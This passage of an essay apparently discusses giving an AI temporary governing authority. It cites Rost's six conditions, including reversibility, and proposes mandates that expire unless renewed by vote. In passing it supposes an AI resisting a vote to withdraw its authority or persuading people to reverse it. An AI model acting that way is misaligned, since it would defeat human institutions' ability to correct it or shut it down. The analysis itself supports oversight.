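It would also help to make the first decision easier to undo. Reversibility is one of six conditions that Rost sets for an AI in a governing role. Identifiable human institutions must have the power to override or end the arrangement without needing abilities greater than their own. He concludes that a superintelligence would fail four of the six, and that the safeguards would tend to weaken together because they all depend on people's ability to oversee the system. A vote to withdraw an AI's authority is of little use if the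 AI can resist the result or persuade people to reverse it.

One reason to give an AI temporary authority, while people can still switch it off, is that the electorate will change. More than two billion people are too young to vote today, and they would never have a vote on a permanent decision made now. The AI's mandate could instead expire after ten years unless a new vote renewed it under the same threshold. Over half of those young people would be adults by the first renewal.
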